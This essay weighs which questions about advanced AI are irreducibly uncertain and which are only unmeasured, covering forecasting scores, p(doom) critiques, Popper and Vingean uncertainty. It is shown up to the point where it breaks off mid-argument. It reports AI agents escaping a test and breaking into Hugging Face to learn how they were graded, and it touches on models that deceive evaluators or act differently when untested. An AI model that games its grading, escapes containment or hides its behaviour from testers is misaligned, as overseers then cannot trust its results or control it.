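# Which questions about advanced AI are irreducibly uncertain and which are merely unmeasured

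## What makes a question irreducibly uncertain or only unmeasured

Debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on questions that nobody can yet answer, such as how fast the technology will improve and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. These questions are open for different reasons. Some concern existing facts that nobody has checked, and an experiment can settle them. Others depend on things that have not happened yet, such as future decisions. Experiments may do very little to answer these questions, which may stay open whatever anyone does.

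A quantity is unmeasured if it already has a definite value that nobody has determined. Suppose a company has given an AI coding assistant to all 500 of its engineers but has never compared their work with and without it. How much faster they now finish their tasks is unmeasured. The company could get a fair estimate within weeks by randomly choosing which tasks the engineers do with the assistant and timing all of them.

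*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports fears among staff at two of the leading AI developers that their companies' unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Whether either company will release its strongest internal model by the end of 2027 depends on choices that executives may not have made yet, which test results and rivals' moves will shape. Someone who could read the internal safety reports would probably forecast better than someone who could not, but some uncertainty would remain until the companies decided. That remaining uncertainty is irreducible because no obtainable evidence would remove it before the event.

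### Chance, ignorance and Knight's distinction

Statisticians distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in a process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is an observer's lack of knowledge about the process. Epistemic uncertainty can exist even when the process is perfectly regular.

Dice are a poor example of chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that a die follows deterministic laws and counts as random only in a model too coarse to track its motion. The paper makes an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which standard theory treats as random by physical law. Engineers often use a practical definition. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric otherwise.

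The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), drew a different line, between "risk", where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty", where the situation is too unusual to form such a group. A champagne maker cannot say which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes an ordinary cost of business. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group of cases to count, and on Knight's account nobody can give a well-founded probability of the outcome. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, and some critics put the risk of an AI catastrophe in this class. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, similarly contrasted roulette with matters about which "we simply do not know", such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty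 years ahead.

Knight saw the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty as a matter of degree. He saw every gradation between a uniform group of insured lives and a unique judgment, and he doubted that anyone ever faces a case with no basis of comparison. He also conceded that the difference has no bearing on what a person facing a single case should do.

### Irreducible relative to what evidence

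How uncertain a coin toss is depends on the observer's evidence. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and a coin launched in exactly the same way each time landed the same way, according to TPR's *The not so random coin toss* (2004). Ordinary tosses are random because human hands vary in force and angle. Diaconis and two colleagues later filmed human tosses at a high frame rate to measure how much the coins wobbled. A wobbling coin spends more of its flight with its starting side up, and from the measurements they predicted that a coin would land on that side about 51% of the time.

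Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested this by counting tosses in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. Their 48 participants tossed coins 350,757 times, and the coins landed on the starting side 50.8% of the time. The rate varied by person, reaching 60% for one participant. Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that it would take about 250,000 tosses to tell 51% from 50% by counting. Analysis of the film had produced nearly the same estimate of the bias from a modest number of observations.

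The right probability of heads is 50% for someone who has not seen how the coin started, about 51% for someone who saw it start heads up, and close to 0% or 100% for someone who knows the settings of the flipping machine. The researchers used their film to measure a tendency rather than to predict single tosses, but because the toss is deterministic, a fast enough camera and computer could in principle predict one. Some uncertainty may remain however good the measurements are. Quantum events are one possible source, and Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes theoretical systems whose future is unknowable even to an observer with complete knowledge of the present.

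Social scientists have had a dispute over the word "irreducible" itself. In a project called the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used 12,942 survey items about American children, collected from birth to age nine, to predict outcomes at age fifteen. For school grades the best algorithm scored 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for every child and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They worked from a standard result about squared error. If Y is the outcome, X the recorded features and f(X) the prediction, then on average

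E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among children with identical recorded features. Lundberg and colleagues call this irreducible error, because no algorithm given only X can remove it. The other term, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for those children. Better algorithms or more training cases can shrink it.

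The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Surveyors had missed some facts they could have recorded, such as the importance of one girl's social network, and had recorded others too coarsely. Some events happened after the last survey used for the predictions. During the one term for which the study recorded grades, a boy whom the researchers call Charles attended an online school from his family's basement, where he often played video games. The algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75.

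Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the split between irreducible and reducible error. They write that statements about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets", so an outcome that can't be predicted from today's surveys may be easy to predict with other data. They attribute reducible error to a wrong model, a badly measured outcome, and missing or badly measured features. Irreducible error is whatever would remain after researchers had fixed all of these, but nobody can tell when they have, because nobody knows what data later researchers will be able to collect.

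This objection to the word is fair, but it does less damage to the finding. Lundberg and colleagues themselves say that changing the task, for instance by using new features, can lower irreducible error. But no survey at age nine, however good, could have recorded a move to the basement that came years later. This is why the definition of irreducible uncertainty counts only evidence that people can obtain, and can obtain before the event. Yan and Rahal accept that time matters, and note that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

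A question can also look irreducible because researchers keep collecting the wrong data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example in which someone has tossed a coin and hidden the result. Observations at place A are fresh coin flips unrelated to the hidden one, so no number of them reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation at place B reveals the result. Young also derives a bound for the case where ordinary sampling only occasionally reaches B and the readings there are noisy. If one draw in 10,000 comes from B, the bound implies that at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 5,000 draws.

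If a trustworthy model and a deceptive one would give the same answers to every item on a test, researchers cannot tell them apart by adding more items of the same sort and need a different kind of observation.

### A working test

Nobody can prove that a question will stay open for ever, so a practical test is more useful than a metaphysical one. The test is whether a measurement that someone can specify now, with stated resources, could bring informed people close to agreement before the event. The answers fall into four groups.

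| Group | What someone can specify now | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable today | A study with existing methods, and its price | How much faster one company's engineers work with an AI assistant |
| Measurable with an instrument still to be built | What the instrument must detect, though no reliable version exists | Whether a model that behaves well in tests behaves equally well when it has no sign of a test |
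| Forecastable with wide error | Evidence that shifts the odds and still leaves informed people some way apart | Whether a given company will release its strongest internal model by the end of 2027 |
| No known method | Nothing that would bring informed people closer together | How people will share out wealth a century after machines take over most work |

The test includes cost because almost any uncertainty looks reducible with unlimited money. A physicist could perhaps model a single throw of a die well enough to beat chance, but for a small bet the work would cost far more than the answer is worth, so it is sensible to treat the throw as random. Measuring the engineers' speed-up would only require them to do some of their tasks without the assistant for a few weeks.

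The condition about agreement guards against measurements that answer a different question from the one asked. *The frame problem in quantitative practice (2026)* distinguishes uncertainty about quantities within a frame (its variables and categories) from uncertainty about whether the frame is adequate. Experts may accept every score on a test of alignment (the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend) and still dispute whether the test measured alignment. Agreement does not guarantee truth, because a field can agree on a bad instrument.

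Any sorting of this kind can become outdated as new measurements become possible. Yan and Rahal give the example of epigenetic data, chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work, which researchers have only recently been able to collect. Many questions also have parts that belong in different groups. For example, the performance of a company's unreleased model on a given safety test is measurable today, even if the company's future response to the result is not.

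### Probability forecasts and how to score them

When measurement leaves doubt, people can still state a probability. They usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The past cases used to calculate it are called the reference class. A fire insurer, for example, counts how many buildings of a certain type burned, then adjusts the figure for the building in question.

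The choice of reference class can change the answer completely. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight notes that American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population at home. This is little evidence of how healthy the Philippines was, because the population at home included the old and the sick. Narrowing the class helps only up to a point, because the forecaster runs out of cases well before the class is perfectly uniform. A perfectly uniform class would also leave no probability to estimate, since, as Knight observed, identical men in identical circumstances would presumably all die at the same moment.

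Knight also noticed that one person's judgments across all sorts of situations can be grouped into a class. Organisers of forecasting tournaments now do this systematically by collecting probabilities on many questions and comparing them with what happened. Each question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding how it is settled. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A superforecaster is a person with a top record in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. That record may not carry over to AI, since calibration also depends on the class of questions used to measure it.

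A forecaster can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new, for example by always repeating a correct base rate. Tournament organisers therefore also use scores that reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as the forecaster becomes more confident in the wrong outcome.

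Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, another gives it 95%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.70² = 0.49 and 0.95² ≈ 0.90. Their logarithmic scores are the natural logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the event not happening, so ln 0.30 ≈ −1.20 and ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. The second forecaster's penalty is about 1.8 times the first's on the Brier score and about 2.5 times on the logarithmic score. A forecast of 100% would have received a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

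One miss cannot show that either forecaster was badly calibrated. Events rated at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten, and even those rated at 95% should fail once in twenty. Over many questions, though, forecasters can expect better results on both scores if they report the probabilities they believe. If events rated at 70% do happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 95% for the same events can expect about 0.27.

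The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for tail risk, the risk of a very rare and very harmful event. If the event does not happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by about 0.0001. If it does happen, they are 0.98 and 0.998, still almost the same, while the logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A tournament that uses only the Brier score therefore gives forecasters hardly any reason to work out whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%.

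## The case that AI risk probabilities have no justification

People disagree about whether human extinction from AI is a tail risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. People in the industry call such a number their "p(doom)". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, cites Hubinger's figure along with a range of 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support Hubinger's number.

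In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on these probabilities, because nobody has given a reason for any particular number that ought to persuade a sceptic. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work or as a guide for private companies. They argue that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, listeners would ask for evidence, and that they should do the same for AI. They call their argument empirical and allow that someone might find a justification in future, though they do not expect it.

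### Past cases, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The most common is to take a base rate from past cases, which works best when those cases closely resemble the new one. They suggest that the choice of data might change an estimate of car accident risk by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Base rates are harder to choose for political events. By 2015 no country had left the eurozone, so a forecaster estimating the probability that Greece would leave could have used past cases of failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

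They place extinction from AI far beyond such cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. They think most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, and that none of these classes helps to answer those questions. Like Knight, they treat the lack of comparable cases as a matter of degree.

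A probability can also come from a theory. A poker player who knows what is in the deck can work out the odds of drawing a particular card without having watched any games. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such calculations for asteroid impacts, where the system is purely physical, but AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and even a correct estimate of computing power would not give the probability of loss of control.

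That leaves personal judgment. They call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and their main evidence is how far the numbers differ. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The participants gave these probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100:

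| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too close to zero to read off the published graph | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' and superforecasters' median estimates differ by a factor of about eight. The estimates of an expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th percentile differ by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds over months of argument.

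Because these forecasts vary so widely, most of them must be far wrong. The spread is weaker evidence that the forecasters had no basis for their numbers, because people can weigh the same evidence differently. Their written reasons are stronger evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor report that these contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, and were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI lowering global temperatures because computers run faster in the cold. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

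### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

Forecasters who cannot explain a forecast can still ask for trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why a good record does not justify trust in extinction forecasts. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to such a different event, the forecasts take decades to settle, and nobody would be around to score a correct prediction of extinction. Organisers can avoid the delay by rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers, a method that did well in tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But this method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, and new participants can now easily copy the medians published after 2022.

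Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining reason is mathematical. They argue that forecasters' records hardly show whether they overestimate rare risks, and they support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, and so overestimates every rarer event. They say it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

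The sum is worth redoing, because the answer depends heavily on one detail of the set-up. Write ε for G's floor, here 0.01, and p for the true probability of an event. The forecasters differ only when p is below ε. On such a question F's expected advantage is (ε − p)² under the Brier score, and under the logarithmic score it is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G behave identically, the advantage d comes to ε³/3 for the Brier score and about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score. These are tiny amounts, 0.00000033 and 0.000025 per question. Luck has to average out before such a gap becomes visible. If V is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on a single question, a normal approximation gives the number of questions needed as

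N ≈ 1.645² × V / d²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance.

In the thought experiment, F and G answer different questions, so each one's score depends partly on luck in which questions they drew. V is then the sum of two ordinary variances, which is 0.5 for the logarithmic score and 0.078 for the Brier score. The formula gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion questions, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they kept only the powers of ε and dropped the constants, so if anything they understated the number of questions needed.

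But forecasting tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions. F and G would then score the same on 99% of them, and the outcomes of those questions wouldn't affect the difference between their scores. V falls to about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. The required numbers become 1.645² × 4/ε² and 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 108,000 and 81,000.

Even then, 99 of every hundred questions give the organisers no information about G's habit. A tournament limited to events with true probabilities below 1% would need a hundredth as many questions.

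| Set-up | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate it | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all on events below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last row slightly understates how many events are needed. Only about five of those 1,080 events would happen, too few for the normal approximation to be accurate, and correcting for this raises the figure for the logarithmic score to about 1,350. The Brier score's apparent disadvantage with rare events also disappears when the forecasters answer the same questions, because the noise in the comparison shrinks along with the reward for accuracy.

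A tournament with a thousand questions about rare events would be large but feasible. The organisers would have to find unlikely events that are mostly independent of each other, since one financial crash could settle dozens of questions at once. Real forecasters do not know the true probabilities either, and their other errors would add noise, but overestimation of this size would still be detectable. Narayanan and Kapoor introduce the problem with one forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million, and that gap is easier to detect than the one between F and G. If the first forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and those probabilities were correct, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the events happened.

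The number of rare-event questions needed to detect a forecaster's probability floor, ε, grows in proportion to 1/ε. Under the logarithmic score, it would take about 108,000 such questions to detect a forecaster who never goes below 0.01%. Forecasting records could therefore show who exaggerates at the level of 1%, where much of the public argument takes place, but probably not who is right between one in ten thousand and one in a million.

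None of this justifies any particular estimate of extinction risk. A forecaster who did well on a thousand rare coups, epidemics and bank failures would have shown skill at forecasting those kinds of events. Whether that skill extends to AI is the reference class problem again, which the corrected calculation doesn't solve. But the mathematical barrier was supposed to hold even if somebody solved that problem, and it doesn't hold at a floor of 1%.

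### Who has to justify the numbers

Much of the argument's force comes from political philosophy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models would burden the companies and researchers who rely on them, and it would owe them an explanation they could examine. A 3% estimate from a forecaster with a good record is not such an explanation. Others, including Hickman (2024) in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, defend using such probabilities in policy.

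Even a small probability of extinction can sway a decision because so many lives are at stake. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who says he does not know how worried to be, joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. This calculation does not require an estimate of the total risk, but it depends on the 0.1%, which Gowers offers only as a supposition. That matters little when the decision is whether to join a panel. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments using the same arithmetic to justify stopping AI development, since even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would outweigh almost any downside.

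Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These selection effects are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate their size.

Another of their reasons is weaker. They argue that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because the penalty is unlimited if they forecast zero and the event happens. They explain in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, while the median may be closer to what people think of as their belief. If someone considers it equally likely that the risk is 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is about 0.34%. The mean is the overall chance of the event given what that person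 believes, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside. They say that because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions, the burden of proof falls on those estimates.

### Whether the argument also undercuts low estimates

If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either, so the lack of a justified estimate is no reason to be confident that the risk is small. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and write that such policies are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A person can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as one can know that seat belts make crashes less deadly without knowing the odds of dying in one. But a claim about direction also needs evidence, and their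 own paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes the consequences of AI policies as uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

In 2024 they argued that governments should choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. In 2025 they developed this into a principle of robustness, under which a policy should stay helpful, or at least harmless, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. Whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reporting, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government all meet this standard. The approach works well for measures like these because a government can adopt them without deciding whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%.

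Looking for policies that are robust across the range of risk estimates works less well when a policy would help if the risk is low but hurt if it is high. *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends promoting competition among AI developers, including through open releases of models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That may be sensible, but someone who put the risk at 10% could hardly accept it, so recommending it implies a judgment that the risk is fairly low.

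The principle about freedom therefore breaks the tie, because it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict something. A critic can reply that people may also reasonably refuse to be exposed to a danger a company creates, and that leaving the company alone imposes the danger on them without their agreement. Better forecasts would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what governments owe to whom.

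### How their view has moved since 2024

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They added that experts are unlikely to reach consensus because evidence will probably not resolve their differences in worldview. They declined to attach probabilities to their own picture, in which AI transforms the economy over decades and people stay in control, but they called it the median outcome. That is a rough probability statement, since a median has about half of the probability on either side. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

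In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted, but asked for a stronger justification when a government restricts an activity before any harm has appeared. They asked for an even stronger one if the restriction falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They were fairly relaxed about milder measures such as voluntary testing before release. This position is more graded than their 2024 one, and it still does not use a probability of extinction.

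Their assessment of the facts has changed more. In an undated set of slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote that the world has work to do to be ready for catastrophic AI risk, "but we're on track". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the whole framework holds "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he was not losing sleep over it.

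A series of security incidents followed. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures against loss of control, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

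Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that other parts of their view have held up. The agents were bad at covering their tracks, and the public learned of their behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, which fits the expectation that dangers will emerge gradually. A few months of incidents is weak evidence for a claim about much more capable systems, which might cover their tracks better. Kapoor and Narayanan would still rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each than estimate one overall chance of disaster.

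In 2024 they wrote that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about extinction from AI. Two years later, evidence changed their own beliefs about how well companies contain their agents and how fast AI's hacking skills improve. Both facts bear on the probability of extinction, though they aren't enough to calculate it, and people could have learned both without waiting for an accident. An outside audit of OpenAI's test environment, for example, could have found the weak containment before any agent got out.

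## The case that some AI futures cannot be predicted even in principle

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone may one day justify a forecast of AI catastrophe. Other writers go further and argue that some forecasts are impossible no matter what evidence people collect. Their main arguments concern future discoveries, agents smarter than the forecaster, forecasts that change people's behaviour, and the limits of computation. Each argument proves something, but usually less than people take it to prove.

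### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its course. He called this belief historicism, and Marx was one of his chief targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, quotes the argument from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Its core is:

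1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trends of his day and could not know what people would later learn about growing food.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Popper argued for it on the grounds that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Alasdair MacIntyre makes the same point in *After Virtue* (1981) using the example of the wheel, as The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains. Anyone predicting the wheel would have had to describe it, and so would already have invented it.

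Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but it does not follow that any such knowledge will ever exist. The objection weakens Popper's claim to have a logical proof but makes little practical difference, because the article also accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably continue, as they always have.

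A more useful reply is that people can predict that a discovery will arrive without knowing its content. Mises Wire mentions that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. They knew what the device would do, and that was enough to forecast that somebody would find a way to make one. Similarly, Malthus could have allowed that farmers might go on finding new techniques without foreseeing any particular one.

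A forecast of arrival can even have a number. Suppose a field has had four comparable breakthroughs in 40 years, and that they come independently of each other at a constant average rate λ of 0.1 a year. The probability of at least one more within t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

which is about 63% for ten years. Nothing in the calculation describes the breakthrough. It does assume that the rate will stay the same, and Popper warned against this kind of assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he distinguished scientific laws from trends such as technical progress, which can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. If the rate halves, the probability falls to 39%, and if it doubles, perhaps because AI systems take over some of the research, it rises to 86%. That is a wide range, but it still excludes a forecaster who says 5%.

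Popper argued formally that no predictor can predict its own future results, and concluded that no society can predict what it will come to know. An outsider who knows more may be able to predict it. For example, a company that has kept a discovery secret can predict fairly well what its rivals will find.

For AI, the argument applies to the content of the next conceptual advance and to whatever depends on that content. Someone who forecasts only that a new way of training models will appear by 2035 cannot say what it will cost, how easily other companies will copy it or what dangers it will bring. Forecasters can still estimate the date, though with a wide margin of error. The argument does not apply to progress that needs no new idea, such as the gain from training existing kinds of model with more computing power, or to facts about models that already exist.

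### Decisions nobody has made yet

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre lists conceptual innovation as one of four sources of unpredictability. The other three are that people cannot predict some of their own future actions, that social life resembles a game between players, and that small accidents can have large effects. All of these matter for a government's choice about AI. A minister who has not decided whether to ban a model can't predict that decision without, in effect, making it. Other governments and companies may be bluffing, and an accident in the week of the vote could change the result.

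A colleague who knows the minister's record may forecast the decision quite well, even if the minister has difficulty doing so. Groups can also be predictable when their members are not. Insurers, for example, forecast deaths in large groups without knowing who will die, so it does not follow from the unpredictability of individuals that groups are unpredictable too, as The North American Anglican claims. MacIntyre did not deny that groups can be predictable, and Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of his book, includes statistical regularities and scheduled behaviour among the predictable parts of life. The share of a thousand companies that will buy a new AI product is therefore easier to forecast than whether one president will sign a treaty.

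MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that the social sciences cannot explain events scientifically because the events are not predictable enough. The philosopher Charles Taylor largely agreed, but he argued in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972) that many human events are unpredictable because people's understanding of themselves is part of what happens. This is an obstacle to very long forecasts. Whether people in 2100 will regard AI systems as fellow citizens depends partly on what they will then mean by "citizen", and nobody can write resolution criteria today that are sure to fit that meaning.

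### Agents more capable than the forecaster

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a mind of greater than human intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the letter. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, used it to develop Vinge's point through chess:

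1. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves.
2. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well.
3. Therefore they could not predict its every move.

The argument is valid but supports only a modest conclusion. The programmers could still foresee obvious moves, such as recapturing a queen. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the claim to prediction without a machine's help, since anyone with a copy of the program could run it on the same position.

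The programmers could predict that Deep Blue would usually win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to riding to the airport in an unfamiliar city with a friend who is driving. The passenger cannot guess the turns but is confident of arriving.

A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows that a forecast of a chess program's moves doesn't determine the forecast of who will win. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer who gives each of them a 5% probability is certain to be well calibrated, because exactly one of them will happen. The observer would make the same forecast for RandomBlue, a hypothetical program that picks its moves at random with those probabilities, but anyone would expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found an advantage that the observer missed, whereas such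 a move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

People can predict that Deep Blue will win because they know what it is trying to achieve. If they don't know an agent's goals, they can infer from its skill only that it will probably achieve them. Some other inferences remain possible, according to Arbital. People who found a well-designed alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. The underlying idea, which Yudkowsky and others call instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have reasons to acquire the same means, such as energy.

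A security team can reasonably guard computing power and passwords against an AI system whose goals it does not know. But whether people would be better or worse off if the system acquired them depends on those goals. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goals from the results of its past actions, which works only if the agent had no reason to behave differently then than it would later. The inference also assumes that the system pursues goals consistently, which researchers would have to check.

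A forecaster can rule out some of an agent's actions without being able to predict which ones it will take. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. In a game as small as noughts and crosses, people already know all the best moves. Developers can similarly make an AI system more predictable by restricting what it can reach, as long as the restrictions hold. They did not hold when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone who knew that the agents were trying to do well on a test might have guessed that they would look for the grading method, but probably not where they would look.

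The argument therefore applies to the particular strategies of a superhuman system with wide access to the world, and also to the outcome if nobody knows the system's goals. It does not rule out predicting the outcome when the goals are known, or predicting systems that are no more capable than the people studying them. The goals of an existing model are a question for measurement.

### Forecasts that change what people do

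In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts. If a service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a prediction of a bank's failure that starts a run on the bank, and noted that prophecies can also be self-defeating. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) credits him with starting a long debate about both. Marx's predictions of revolution may have been self-defeating. McDonough points out that capitalists could read them and change their practices to prevent a revolution.

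The argument against public forecasts runs as follows:

1. A published forecast changes what people do, and so changes the probability of the event.
2. If the forecaster corrects for this and publishes again, people react to the new forecast too.
3. Therefore the corrections never end, and no published forecast can be right.

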